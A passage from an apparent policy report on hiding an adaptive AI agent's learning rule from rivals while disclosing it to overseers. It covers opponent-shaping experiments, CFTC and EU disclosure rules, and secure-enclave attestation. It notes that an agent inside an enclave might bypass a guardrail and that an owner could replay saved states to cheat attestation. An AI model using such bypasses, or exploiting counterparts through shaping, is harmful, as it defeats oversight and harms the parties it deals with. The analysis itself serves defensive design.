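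The test covered every game except poker, with five hidden programs per game and five challenger models, for about 81,000 simulated games. For every challenger model, the average win rate was lowest with no information, higher with the reconstruction and highest with the true code. Keeping the code secret therefore limited a rival's advantage but did not remove it, since even a partial reconstruction helped.

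These results probably overstate somewhat how good the reconstructions are, because Rahmani and colleagues chose the five programs in each game that the models had recovered best. The instructions also discouraged challengers from using exploits that depended on the exact code, which may have made the true code look less valuable than it was.

The advantage of seeing the true code depended on the challenger. GPT-5 did almost as well without information as with it. Its first attempts benefited from the code, but it soon found good counter-strategies from the results of its games alone, and the benefit shrank towards zero. Weaker models such as DeepSeek-v3.2 and Grok-4.1-fast hardly improved without information, so they kept benefiting from the code through all five rounds.

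Rahmani and colleagues also report that challengers with a low win rate in the uninformed condition gained more from the code, with correlations between −0.41 and −0.81. Part of this correlation comes from how the gain is calculated. It is the informed win rate minus the uninformed one, so bad luck in the uninformed games lowers the uninformed win rate and raises the gain. The difference in how long the benefit lasted is better evidence that secrecy hinders weak rivals more than strong ones.

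### From fixed programs to learners

The hidden programs in these experiments applied the same code in every game and did not learn. Rahmani and colleagues warn that agents which adapt, or which react to probing, may be much harder to reconstruct. The models recovered the equivalent of a learner's current policy, not of its family or settings.

A rival can exploit a copy of the current policy, but the copy goes out of date as the agent learns. To recover the learning rule, the rival has to see how the policy changes after different experiences, and a live agent goes through only one sequence of experiences. Recorded games can also reveal less about a learner than about a fixed program, because the learner's policy may change slightly after every game, leaving each version observed only once.

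A rival might still work out a hidden learning rule, for two reasons. First, a learning rule can be far shorter than a game strategy. The typical BattleSnake program in the benchmark had 234 lines, while exponential weights fits in a few. Second, if the agent is a commercial product, a rival may be able to buy a copy, reset it at will and feed it any history it likes, as an overseer would.

The benchmark therefore gives good evidence that a developer can't rely on hiding an agent's current behavior. It doesn't show how quickly a language model could work out the agent's learning rule, which overseer-only disclosure is meant to keep from rivals.

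### Steering a learner without identifying its rule

A rival may not need to reconstruct the hidden rule. Lee and colleagues built DUOS (Discovered Update Rule for Opponent Shaping), an agent that never sees its opponent's policy, payoffs or learning rule. It knows its own payoff table and policy, and it sees both players' moves.

DUOS consists of two neural networks, one that plays the game and one that acts as the update rule. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the playing network has a probability of cooperating in the opening round and another for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The other network adjusts these probabilities after every 20-round match, based on what happened in it.

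Lee and colleagues trained the second network over many simulated lifetimes of 100 matches, and rewarded it for the agent's payoff over the whole lifetime. They gave it no instruction to shape other agents. In the first stage of training, 40% of the weight went to lifetimes against copies of itself, 40% to lifetimes against naive learners, and the rest to lifetimes against opponents that almost always cooperated or almost always defected. They then froze the second network and ran DUOS for 50 matches against a naive learner.

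At the start, each player cooperated in about half of the rounds. In the last match, the naive learner cooperated in 92.9% of rounds and DUOS in 16.4%. In this version of the game, each player gets 3 if both cooperate. If only one cooperates, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets nothing. DUOS earned 3.96 per round over the 50 matches, and the naive learner earned 0.90.

The naive learner ended up cooperating because of the way DUOS changed its policy from match to match, as one would expect from opponent shaping. To check whether DUOS had simply found a policy that makes cooperation the best reply, Lee and colleagues replayed each lifetime with DUOS using its final policy in every match. The same learner then cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds in the last match, and DUOS earned 1.37 per round there instead of 4.39.

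DUOS didn't read the learner's rule, but it had practised on learners of the same family. Its training was in effect a guess about which rules it would meet, like the list in Ahmadi and colleagues' method. Hiding the learner's settings would have made little difference, because the naive learner in the test had a step size of 25, while those DUOS met in training had step sizes of at most 10. Hiding an unusual family might have helped more, since Lee and colleagues' other opponents were mostly shapers themselves, and DUOS earned less than its opponent in six of its eight pairings in the prisoner's dilemma.

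The test also made the naive learner unusually easy to steer, because after each match it received DUOS's exact policy and took an exact gradient step in response. A real agent would have to estimate that policy from a few noisy observations and would respond less predictably.

In the Coin Game, which has many more situations, DUOS failed to shape its opponent, and its update rule turned into an ordinary learning rule. But SHAPER, an earlier agent that Lee and colleagues entered in the same tournament, exploited a naive learner there, earning 0.53 per step while the learner lost 0.75. SHAPER had trained against naive learners, and it too acted only on its own observations. So the failure appears to come from the form of DUOS's rule in that game, and a rival could choose a different method.

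### Training a rule to resist exploiters

The same study contains some encouragement for developers. Lee and colleagues trained DUOS for six more rounds. In each round they froze its rule, trained a new exploiter against it, added that exploiter to the pool of opponents and trained DUOS again. The exploiters practiced against the exact rule and could also see its state, because they saw DUOS's current policy before every match.

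Lee and colleagues then measured how much a fresh exploiter could gain compared with a simple reference strategy. In matching pennies, this figure fell from 0.376 to 0.144 per round, and it fell in all ten runs. In the prisoner's dilemma, it fell from 0.106 to 0.078, a change small enough to be due to chance.

Training against exploiters can therefore reduce the harm from a rival that has worked out the rule, but it offers no guarantee. In matching pennies, an agent that tosses a fair coin every round can't be exploited, so 0.144 is still worse than the simplest safe play. In the game of Chicken, where the player who gives way loses out and both suffer if neither does, a rule that Lee and colleagues trained in the same way gave exploiters a gain of 0.885. The prisoner's dilemma rule, which had not been trained on Chicken, gave them only 0.020. The Chicken rule earned more in the tournament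 because it gave way to aggressive opponents, but exploiters can take advantage of that behavior.

### Shaping among language-model agents

The learners described so far were all small networks or formulas. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) tried shaping with language models on both sides. Each player was a copy of gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model, which read a description of the game and chose its action by outputting a single token. The naive learner also saw the outcome of the previous round. After each episode of 20 rounds, a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted the naive learner's weights to raise that learner's own payoff.

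The shaper saw the previous outcome too, along with a running count of how often each combination of actions had occurred. It had no access to the learner's weights or learning algorithm. Its own weights changed only after each five-episode trial, in the direction that raised its total payoff over the trial. The learner updated five times during each trial, so the shaper's total payoff reflected any change it had caused in the learner.

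When two naive learners played the prisoner's dilemma, they ended in mutual defection, each with a payoff of 1 per round. When a shaper replaced one of them, it led the remaining learner into outcomes the shaper could exploit. Garcia Segura and colleagues found the same in matching pennies and Chicken. In cooperative games, shapers used the same method to coordinate with the learner and raise the joint payoff.

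Any counterpart can keep a count of past outcomes, so hiding the learning algorithm would not have stopped this shaper. However, the shaper needed a lot of practice. Training ran for 200 to 300 epochs, and Garcia Segura and colleagues evaluated each shaper with the learner it had trained alongside. A rival who met an unfamiliar agent in the market would have to practice on a substitute and hope that the real agent learned in a similar way.

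The learner in these experiments also changed through weight updates, while many deployed language-model agents keep their weights fixed and adapt through notes, stored memories or the text of the conversation. Part of their learning rule is therefore how the model responds to that text, and neither the developer nor a rival can write that part down as a formula. These experiments don't test whether a rival can steer that kind of learning.

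### What slows a rival down

Two results suggest that secrecy protects an agent best in its early dealings with a capable rival, so short encounters help. In Lee and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma tournament, DUOS averaged 1.95 per round over 10 matches and 2.18 over 50. In matching pennies, the figures were 0.054 and 0.073. These are averages over all its opponents, most of which were not naive learners, so they give only a rough idea of how fast DUOS exploits any given opponent. In Rahmani and colleagues' test, the true code helped GPT-5 most in the first 30 games.

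Keeping each encounter short won't always hide the rule, because a rival can learn from all the play it observes. If a thousand customers run copies of the same agent, a rival that deals with each of them once gets a thousand encounters with the same rule. Rivals could also share their records.

A large family of possible rules does not by itself protect the agent. In Ahmadi and colleagues' bandit method, going from 20 candidates to 2,000 multiplies the deduction by ten and moves the point where the guarantee begins from about 16,000 rounds to 1.6 million. But an exploiter facing deterministic rules could narrow 2,000 candidates to one with 11 tests, or about 550 rounds, if each test removed half of them. Having many candidates therefore helps only if they are hard to tell apart in ordinary play and still call for different plans. Rules with a hidden threshold, like that of the learner that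 plays Right until its counterpart has lost enough, meet both conditions.

None of these studies varied the size of the family to measure how much longer a rival needs when it is larger. The closest test is RevengeBench, where the hidden programs were not drawn from a list and the models still recovered much of the programs' behaviour, although these programs, again, don't learn.

Changing the rule from time to time seems the most promising defence, but none of the four papers tests it. Ahmadi and colleagues assume one rule throughout the game, the programs in RevengeBench never change, and the learners that DUOS and the language-model shapers exploited kept the same learning rule. In principle, a developer could publish a list of 20 acceptable rules and keep secret only which one is in use, so that this choice serves as the secret key in Kerckhoffs's principle.

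The rule would have to change before the rival finishes its tests. For 20 deterministic rules with a memory of 50, that could mean a change about every 250 rounds. If the agent starts learning afresh each time, it performs worse. Hartline's bound on the regret of exponential weights with three actions rises from about 0.02 a round over ten thousand rounds to 0.13 over 250. The agent could lose less by carrying its totals over from one rule to the next, but the developer would then need a new proof that the combination has low regret. Overseers also have to learn of each change before it takes effect, or they would be predicting the agent from a rule it no longer uses.

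## Whether inspectors and auditors can keep the rule secret

A rival that can't work out an agent's learning rule from its play might still get it from an overseer. Disclosing the rule only to overseers therefore requires confidentiality terms that specify who stores the rule, who may ask to see it and for what reasons, where they may read it, what they may copy, and what happens to anyone who leaks it.

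A long public argument over such terms took place in US futures markets between 2015 and 2020. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates those markets, wanted access to the source code of automated trading firms. These firms resemble the owner of an adaptive agent because they compete with one another and could lose money if a rival learned their programs' trading rules. The comparison is imperfect because many trading programs don't learn.

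### The 2015 proposal

The CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading* (Regulation AT, 2015) proposed risk controls for automated trading. It would also have required each firm to keep a repository of its source code, with a record of who made each important change, when and why. The repository would have come under the CFTC's ordinary rule on business records. The National Law Review's *CFTC Issues Sweeping Proposed Rulemaking Regarding Automated Trading* explains that this rule opens records to any representative of the CFTC or the Justice Department, and that firms must produce them promptly on request.

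Before the CFTC proposed rules for automated trading in 2015, it needed a subpoena to obtain a firm's trading code. According to WilmerHale's *CFTC Proposes Regulations for Automated Trading* (2015), the agency and the firm often negotiated the terms on which the firm released the code and the agency held it.

The futures industry's trade association, FIA, objected that source code shows how a firm will trade as well as how it has traded. An overseer would want an agent's learning rule for the same reason. FIA compared the CFTC to a food inspector, who can examine the kitchen and take samples but has no right to the secret recipe. The comparison depends on a sample showing what the next batch will contain, so it fits less well for an agent whose behavior changes as it learns.

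Better Markets, an advocacy group, called the source-code provisions the most important part of the proposal. It argued that regulators could not reconstruct a manipulative algorithm from market data alone. The partial reconstructions in RevengeBench suggest that this claim is now too strong.

Other commenters doubted that the CFTC's staff could understand the code. Participants at a public roundtable in June 2016 added that an inspector might need the program's logs as well as its code to see whether market data, a changed setting or a piece of code triggered a particular trade. Likewise, an overseer can predict little from a learning rule without knowing the agent's current state.

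### The 2016 version

The CFTC published an amended proposal in November 2016, after a 2-to-1 vote. It covered only firms that traded an average of at least 20,000 contracts a day, which was about 120 firms according to FIA (2016). The CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading* (2016) explained that the agency wanted firms to preserve their code so that it could investigate events such as market disruptions, and that it had never wanted routine access to everyone's code or a central store of it.

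Under the new text, the firm would keep the code for five years. Nobody at the CFTC could see it unless the commissioners voted to approve a subpoena or a "special call", a demand for records that the director of market oversight would carry out.

| | Subpoena | 2015 proposal | 2016 special call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The commissioners, by vote | Any CFTC or Justice Department representative | The commissioners, by vote |
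| Usual reason | A suspected violation | None needed | Market oversight, for example after unusual trading |
| Can the firm contest it first? | Yes, in court | The proposal gave it no formal process | The proposal set out no procedure |
| Terms of reading | Often negotiated | Prompt production on request | Chosen by the director of market oversight |

The director could choose to read the code at the firm's offices, on a computer with no network connection, or on the CFTC's own secure systems. Anyone who leaked the code would face penalties under existing law. The Commodity Exchange Act bars the agency from releasing trade secrets, a CFTC rule forbids current and former employees to disclose confidential information, and a federal criminal statute makes disclosure punishable by fines, dismissal and imprisonment. The CFTC trains its staff on these duties every year and reminds them before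 they leave the agency.

The proposal defined source code broadly enough to cover most of a learning rule. The definition included formulas, scripts, configuration files, trading parameters and logic built into chips. For an agent that uses exponential weights, this would cover the formula and the learning rate, and also the objective if the firm had written it into the code or a configuration file.

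An inspector might still have lacked the agent's past states. Firms had to keep change records and logs only if they produced them in the ordinary course of business. If an agent overwrote its totals after every trade and logged nothing, the inspector could read the rule but could not reconstruct how the agent had reached an earlier decision. The CFTC asked firms how they stored configurations and parameters, which suggests it had not settled this point.

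A second gap concerned software from outside vendors. A trading firm would have had to produce its vendor's code as well as its own, but the vendor Trading Technologies said it did not give customers access to its code. AIMA, an association of investment managers, had warned that vendors might stop serving the firms. The owner of an AI agent could face the same difficulty if another company trained the agent's model. The owner may know what goals and memory it gave the agent but not how the model responds to them, so an overseer would also have to question the model's developer.

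### Giancarlo's dissent

One commissioner, J. Christopher Giancarlo, voted against the amended proposal. In *Statement of Dissent by Commissioner J. Christopher Giancarlo* (2016), he argued that the special call took away the firm's chance to contest the scope, timing and manner of disclosure. He saw no gain in speed to offset this, since a subpoena and a special call both need a vote of the commissioners. He also warned that market-oversight staff could pass the code to the enforcement division, allowing it to avoid the subpoena process.

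The CFTC replied that its market-oversight staff sometimes need to understand a program when nobody is under formal investigation. This is a strong reason for any overseer that hopes to prevent harm, because an auditor that can read an agent's learning rule only after suspecting a violation can't use the rule to predict that violation. But an overseer could answer much of Giancarlo's objection by letting the owner dispute the terms of a preventive inspection before it begins.

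Giancarlo's other main concern was security. Hackers had recently breached the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, and taken 21.5 million personnel records from the Office of Personnel Management. A former employee of a banking regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, had copied thousands of files onto two thumb drives before retiring, and could not find the drives when the agency asked for them. Giancarlo added that the CFTC's own special calls had already led to accidental disclosures of confidential information, but he gave no details.

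He wanted the rule itself to require the CFTC to read code only on the owner's premises or on computers without an internet connection, and to return the code afterwards. The amended proposal mentioned both ways of reading the code as options but required neither. The law firm Crowell & Moring similarly pointed out that the penalties do nothing to secure the CFTC's computer network against outsiders.

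Timothy Massad, the CFTC's chairman, answered the complaint about property rights by saying that the agency would only look at records and that the trader could keep trading. FIA quotes his view that nobody should be able to "hide behind their machines". His answer doesn't address leaks. If a rival learns a firm's rule, the firm can still trade, but the rival may be able to steer the firm's program.

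Giancarlo's safeguards would protect some parts of an agent better than others. Letting people read the agent only on the owner's premises or inside a secure enclave makes it hard for them to carry away a large program or a neural network's weights. It does little to protect a short learning rule such as exponential weights, which a reader could memorise in a minute. For a rule like that, the terms of access have to control who reads it and what those people do afterwards.

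### The withdrawal

In June 2020 the CFTC voted 3 to 2 to abandon both versions of its proposed rule. It also ruled out compelling firms to hand over source code without a subpoena in *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020). Commissioner Brian Quintenz called the earlier plan for access to code an overreach that was probably unconstitutional. No court decided whether the plan was constitutional, because the rule never took effect.

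Two commissioners opposed the withdrawal. Dan Berkovitz conceded that some elements of Regulation AT might have been "a bridge too far", but thought the agency should keep working from the proposal and the comments on it. Rostin Behnam pointed to the "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated selling contributed to a sudden fall and recovery in prices, and to the coding error that cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 2012.

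On the same day, the CFTC proposed three principles that would require exchanges to have rules to prevent, detect and limit disruptions from electronic trading, risk controls on every electronic order, and a procedure for telling the CFTC about significant disruptions. The CFTC would supervise these safeguards without requiring trading firms to disclose their code, which is closer to auditing conduct than to disclosing code only to overseers.

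The withdrawal of Regulation AT is good evidence that firms will resist preventive disclosure, even to a public agency whose staff can go to prison for leaking. No inspector ever read any code under the regulation, so we have to judge the risk of leaks by how regulators have handled other secrets.

### What regulators have leaked

In 2011 Senator Bernie Sanders published the names and positions of more than 200 oil and fuel traders. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) had collected the data in 2008. McCallion's *Commodity trading data leak relights speculation debate* dates the positions to the months before oil reached its record price. According to Finextra's *FIA 'shocked and outraged' after Senator leaks oil trading data*, an internal investigation found no evidence that a CFTC employee had given Sanders the documents. Reuters reported that the CFTC was obliged to give them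 to a House committee that had formally requested them, and that they then reached the Senate.

If that account is right, the CFTC's staff could have followed every confidentiality rule and the secret would still have come out. Overseers often answer to overseers of their own, and confidentiality terms that bind only the first overseer don't prevent disclosure by the second. A learning rule can also stay sensitive for longer than a trader's positions, because an agent may still be using the same rule three years later, when the positions are mostly out of date.

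The rule could also leak through outside experts. The CFTC used to let academic economists work with its market data, but it closed the programme after CME Group, which runs the largest US futures exchanges, complained that the agency had shared sensitive information with outside researchers. GlobalCapital's *CME Prompts CFTC To Close Research Program* reports that the complaint appears to have been the reason. The trading firm Themis Trading says the programme shrank from 39 economists in December 2012 to 11 in January 2014. An agency that needs outside help to understand a learning rule would also have to choose between getting that help and limiting who sees the rule.

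In March 2026 the CFTC's inspector general began to investigate a claim that an analyst in the agency's market-oversight division had passed confidential information to an outsider. The division's director would have carried out the special calls. The CFTC Office of Inspector General's *Summary of Investigation into Alleged Disclosure of Confidential Information by Market Analyst* (2026) reports no evidence of a leak. It did find that the analyst had misused a government email account, improperly given advice on a commodity-related matter and created an appearance of illegal acts. The agency can evidently investigate its own staff and report within three months, but a finding of no evidence doesn't prove that nothing leaked.

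None of these cases involved source code, and they are too few to estimate how often inspectors leak. A leaked learning rule would be harder to notice than a list of traders on a senator's website, because a rival would have good reason to use it quietly. An owner who realised that a rival was exploiting its agent could not easily blame the inspector, since the rival might have inferred the rule from play. This difficulty in tracing leaks would make penalties a weaker deterrent.

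### Descriptions instead of code in Europe

MiFID II, the main EU law on investment services, requires firms that use algorithmic trading to tell their national authority that they do so. Under article 17(2), which appears in *Authorisation and Operating Conditions for Investment Firms*, the authority may then require, regularly or whenever it chooses, a description of the firm's strategies, details of the trading parameters or limits, and its main risk controls. An earlier draft would have made firms provide such a description at least once a year, according to the UK Government's *Regulatory scrutiny of algorithmic trading systems*.

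High-frequency firms must also store records of their algorithms for at least five years. According to Norton Rose Fulbright's *MiFID II / MiFIR series*, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) proposed that these records name the person in charge of each algorithm and describe what kind of decisions it makes.

A developer can describe the purpose of a large trading program to a supervisor while omitting the details a rival would need to copy it. This doesn't work for a short learning rule. A developer who writes "the agent uses exponential weights" has revealed the rule's family, and an exploiter in Deng and colleagues' game needed to know little more than that. A vaguer description wouldn't let the overseer predict what the agent will do.

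The firm's own staff do much of the detailed checking. The European Commission's technical standard RTS 6 (2016) requires a firm's compliance staff to understand in general terms how its algorithms work and to stay in continuous contact with colleagues who know the details. The firm must also review its algorithms every year and write a validation report. This keeps the rule inside the company, but the people who know it best work for the agent's owner.

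These duties still apply to firms that buy their software from a vendor. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) says that a firm's contracts with vendors should give it enough information to show that it complies, and should let it stop the algorithm without the vendor's consent. The briefing is guidance for national supervisors, and ESMA (2026) describes it as non-binding.

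The briefing also lists retraining a machine-learning component among the changes after which a firm should consider retesting its algorithm, and warns that a series of small adjustments can add up to a large untested one. An agent that learns from every trade changes its behaviour slightly all day, so a firm can't retest it after each change, and a description of its current strategy soon goes out of date. A description of the learning rule would stay accurate for longer because it also covers how the strategy changes. European supervisors therefore have a good reason to ask for the learning rule, and their power to demand descriptions of strategies and parameters plausibly covers it.

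Until the end of 2020, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority had to pass a firm's strategy information to the authority responsible for a trading venue in another European country if that authority asked for it, according to Better Regulation's *Provision of information to other competent authorities*. Such sharing helps supervisors follow a firm across borders, but it also means more people see the information.

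The risk of a leak grows with the number of readers, even if each one is trustworthy. Suppose that each reader has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking the rule in any year, independently of the others. With five readers, the chance of a leak within a year is about 0.5%. With fifty readers over five years, it is about 22%. The one-in-a-thousand figure is only an assumption, but the growing risk explains why an owner might accept a single inspection and still refuse to file its rule with every regulator in every country where the agent operates.

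### Access to AI developers

The EU's AI Act currently adds little for trading agents. ESMA notes that the Act does not class AI-based algorithmic trading as high-risk, although the EU reviews the list of high-risk uses every year. The Act gives the European Commission more access to general-purpose models, such as the large language models on which many agents run. The developer of such a model must document how it trained the model, including the methods, the main design choices and what the model is meant to optimise, and the Commission can request this documentation under article 91. If the documents are not enough, or if the Commission is investigating a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model under article 92 and ask for access to the source code. It can also appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

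These powers cover the procedure that trained the model, but they may not cover how an agent built on it learns. A company that deploys an agent can add its own memory, instructions and rewards, which the model's developer may never see. The Commission could therefore know a lot about how the model was trained and still know little about how a particular pricing agent will respond to next week's sales.

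The EU AI Act is more specific about secrecy than Regulation AT was. Article 78 requires the Commission, national authorities and everyone else involved in applying the Act to protect trade secrets, including source code. Authorities may request only the data they strictly need, must secure it adequately, and must delete it when they no longer need it. These rules provide part of what Giancarlo wanted, but they don't require authorities to read the code on the developer's premises. The Act's fines for general-purpose models apply to developers that withhold information, not to people who leak it, so the punishment for a leak depends on employment rules, national law and contracts.

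AI laboratories have also begun to offer access voluntarily. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to embedding outside evaluators, which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment. An embedded evaluator could in principle study a learning rule on the premises and ask the people who wrote it how it works. But a laboratory can withdraw its pledge, and the pledge gives the evaluator no legal right to see any particular document.

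A contract with the laboratory would presumably require the evaluator to keep the rule secret. Such a contract can easily be too broad. One that forbids the evaluator to disclose anything learned on the premises protects the rule from rivals but also lets the laboratory suppress a warning about it. A better contract would keep the formula, settings and objective confidential while allowing the evaluator to report dangerous behaviour to a regulator without the laboratory's permission. This would also remove one motive for leaking. Sanders defended publishing the traders' positions by saying that the CFTC had hidden them from the public for nearly three years, and an evaluator with no authorised way to raise an alarm might reason the same way.

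## Whether secure enclaves can hide a rule and vouch for it

Confidentiality terms work only if the people who read the rule keep to them. A *secure enclave* relies on hardware instead. It is an isolated part of a processor that runs a program while hiding the program's code and data from anyone with access to the machine, including its operator. The processor can also sign a statement identifying the program the enclave is running. In principle, an overseer could read and approve an agent's learning rule once, and rivals could then check that the agent runs an approved rule without seeing the rule.

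### How an enclave vouches for a program

Engineers also call enclaves trusted execution environments, or TEEs. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory, so the operating system and the cloud company's software cannot read it. Early enclaves such as Intel's SGX protect a single process. Newer ones, including Intel's TDX, AMD's SEV-SNP and Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, protect a whole virtual machine, which gives them enough memory for some machine learning.

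When a program starts in an enclave, the hardware computes a *measurement* $m$, which is a hash of the program. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters a single character. The program can then ask for an *attestation*, a signed statement that ties the program to what it did:

$$\sigma = \text{Sign}_K\big(m,\ \text{Hash}(x, r)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the program's input, $r$ is its output, and $K$ is a signing key that should never leave the hardware. A verifier who has the program's source code can compute $m$ independently and compare it with the attested value. The verifier also checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates and hashes $x$ and $r$ to confirm that nobody changed them. In many systems, the verifier also sends a random number that the attestation must include, so that nobody can pass off an old attestation as a new one.

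The verifier needs to trust the manufacturer to guard its keys and write sound firmware, but doesn't need to trust the machine's operator. With Nitro Enclaves, Amazon both supplies the enclave and runs the data centre.

### Auditing a model without handing it over

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses enclaves when a developer won't release its model and an auditor won't release its test questions because the developer could use them to cheat. The paper divides the work into three protocols.

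1. **Preparing the model.** The enclave creates an encryption key and attests that the key belongs to it. The developer checks the attestation and sends the model in encrypted form. The enclave shrinks the model by *quantization*, which stores each weight in fewer bits, and signs a statement linking the hashes of the full and the smaller model.
2. **Running the audit.** The developer sends the smaller model to a fresh enclave, and the auditor sends its test program and questions. The enclave runs the test and publishes one overall result, with an attestation tying it to the hashes of the model and the test.
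3. **Linking later use to the audit.** A third enclave downloads the earlier attestations and loads the developer's model. If the model's hash doesn't match the audited one, the enclave shuts down. Otherwise a user can send it an encrypted prompt, and each reply comes with an attestation linking the model, the audit result, the prompt and the reply.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Nitro Enclaves that ran a 4-bit quantized version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open language model. They tested it on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks covering summarising, multiple-choice knowledge questions and toxic language.

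| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Knowledge questions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 processor cores, 4-bit model | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| No enclave, 4 cores, 4-bit model | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| No enclave, 8 cores, 4-bit model | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6% |
| Graphics processor, 16-bit model | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

The enclave roughly doubled the cost because it needed a larger machine. The rest of the extra cost came from running the model without a graphics processor, because Nitro Enclaves don't support them. Schnabl and colleagues report that the prototype cost 21.7 times as much as running the model on a graphics processor, but that ratio matches the 4-core run without an enclave. Their figures give about 48 times with the enclave. They expect an overhead of about five times on graphics processors that support enclaves.

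The gap in accuracy overstates the loss from quantization. The last set-up also allowed longer inputs, and the 4-bit model's score rises to 57.4% if we exclude answers in the wrong format. In a separate test outside the enclave, with the same exclusion, the 4-bit model scored 56.2% and an 8-bit version 57.5%. Summaries suffered more in the main test. The 4-bit model's summaries had an average similarity to the reference summaries of 0.47, compared with 0.58 for the 16-bit model's. The two models gave toxic replies about equally often, at 12 and 13 out of 500.

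A developer could have the small model audited and deploy the full one, on the grounds that the first closely approximates the second. This substitution is riskier with an agent that learns, because rounding can change what it learns. In the alternating game, the follow-the-leader agent plays the safe option c only because of the tiny reward *s*. If quantization rounded *s* to zero, the agent would break the tie by playing a, and the exploiter would earn one point per round instead of half a point.

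A short learning rule such as exponential weights needs no quantization, because it takes only a few multiplications per round. But a short rule is easier to leak in the second protocol, where the auditor's test program can read the rule, the developer never sees that program, and the enclave publishes the result. One published number reveals almost nothing about a model with billions of weights, but it could reveal the learning rate if a careless or dishonest auditor published that as the score. The enclave should therefore report only a pass or a fail.

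### What an attestation leaves out

Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, use the same hardware to prove only that an agent's reply went through a particular guardrail, a program that screens what the agent says or does. The guardrail's code is public. The developer loads its private agent into the enclave after the guardrail, as secret data that the measurement doesn't cover.

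They tested the system with agents built on OpenClaw, an open-source agent program. When they altered the guardrail's code, the attestation or the reply, verification failed in all 210 trials. Replies and guardrail checks took 25% to 38% longer than without an enclave. Producing an attestation took about 98 milliseconds, and checking one took 5.

Jin and colleagues warn against reading such an attestation as proof of safety. One of the guardrails, Llama Guard 3, caught only 54% of the unsafe examples in their test. A dishonest developer can study the public code and build an agent that gets past the guardrail. If the private agent can run commands inside the enclave, it might bypass the guardrail altogether, so Jin and colleagues suggest letting developers load only text prompts that the enclave can't execute.

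The attestation also covers only what runs inside the enclave. In these experiments the language model, GPT-5.1, ran on outside servers, so a verifier could confirm which service the program called but not what happened there. If an agent learns by writing notes for a language model to read, and the enclave holds only the notes and the surrounding code, the attestation covers only part of the agent's learning rule.

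### An enclave for a rule that keeps learning

The nearest published design to overseer-only disclosure is for research grants. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) considers a funding agency that scores proposals with a language model. Applicants who knew the scoring criteria could write their proposals to suit them, but auditors need to verify that the agency used the criteria it had adopted. The agency therefore publishes hashes of its approved model, criteria, prompt and software in a log that nobody can change unnoticed. An enclave scores each proposal, and the enclave's attestation has to match the hashes in the log.

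Bicakci describes an architecture but reports no prototype. He acknowledges that applicants could still infer something about the criteria from funding decisions. Rivals of an adaptive agent would have far more evidence, since they see its moves in every round. The agent also changes as it plays, unlike the fixed grant model.

The scheme below is this report's own adaptation to a rule that keeps learning, and nobody has tested it.

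1. The developer gives the overseer the whole rule, including its settings and objective. The overseer reads it, tests it and signs its fingerprint.
2. A public program, the *loader*, starts in an enclave. The developer checks the loader's attestation and sends it the rule in encrypted form. The loader computes the rule's fingerprint and shuts down if the overseer hasn't signed it.
3. In each round, the enclave takes in the counterpart's move and the agent's payoff, updates the agent's state, draws an action and signs it. It then saves the new state to disk in encrypted form.
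4. The counterpart checks the loader's attestation and the signature on the action. This tells it that an approved rule chose the action, but not which rule.

The fingerprint needs some care, because a plain hash can't hide a short rule. If an overseer published its approved fingerprints, a rival could hash every likely rule and look for a match. Twenty standard programs with 10,000 possible learning rates each make 200,000 candidates, which a laptop can hash in about a second. The developer can prevent this by adding a long random number $s$ to the file before hashing it:

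$$F = \text{Hash}(\text{rule},\ s)$$

The overseer also receives $s$ and can check $F$, but a rival would have to guess both $s$ and the rule. Giving each copy of the agent a different $s$ would also keep rivals from seeing which copies share a rule.

Speed should not be a serious obstacle. In Bicakci's design, the enclave creates a signing key when it starts, has the hardware attest to that key once, and signs each output itself. Attesting to every action separately would limit the agent to about ten actions a second at the speed Jin and colleagues measured. The machine they rented cost $0.192 an hour, or about $1,700 a year, compared with about $90 a year for an ordinary small one.

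One benefit is that fewer people need to read the rule, because other regulators could rely on the first overseer's signature without opening the file. At the leak rate assumed earlier, cutting the number of readers from fifty to five lowers the risk of a leak over five years from about 22% to 2.5%.

The overseer could also attach a public promise to its approval, such as "this agent cooperates with cooperators". Counterparts would have to trust the overseer's judgement, because the hardware can't check whether the statement is true. (Zero-knowledge proofs could reduce that reliance, but Bicakci considers them too costly for large language models at present.)

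### Restoring an old state

Schnabl and colleagues start every session with empty memory and no saved data, so that one user's prompts can't leak to the next. An agent that learns has to keep its state between sessions, which can let the owner cheat. Encryption keeps the owner from reading or editing the saved file, but the owner can still load yesterday's copy, which is genuine, and erase whatever the agent has learned since.

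The owner could even choose the agent's actions this way. Suppose a pricing agent has a 1% probability of charging the collusive price. If it draws any other price, the owner discards the result, restores the previous state and tries again. Getting the collusive price takes about a hundred attempts on average. The attestation is valid because the approved rule produced that price.

To prevent this, the enclave can number every saved state and check the number against a counter the owner doesn't control, perhaps one the overseer runs. The counter has to advance before the enclave reveals the action, or the owner could see the action first. The enclave could also compute each draw from a secret seed and the round number, so that repeating a round with the same inputs gives the same action.

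A counter that strict will sometimes lock out an honest owner whose machine crashes after the counter advances but before the new state is saved. The overseer would then have to authorise a restart from an older state, and should record every such restart because an owner could fake a crash.

The same counter would hinder a rival who buys a copy of the agent to study it, because the rival could run each copy through only one history.

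### Approving changes to the rule

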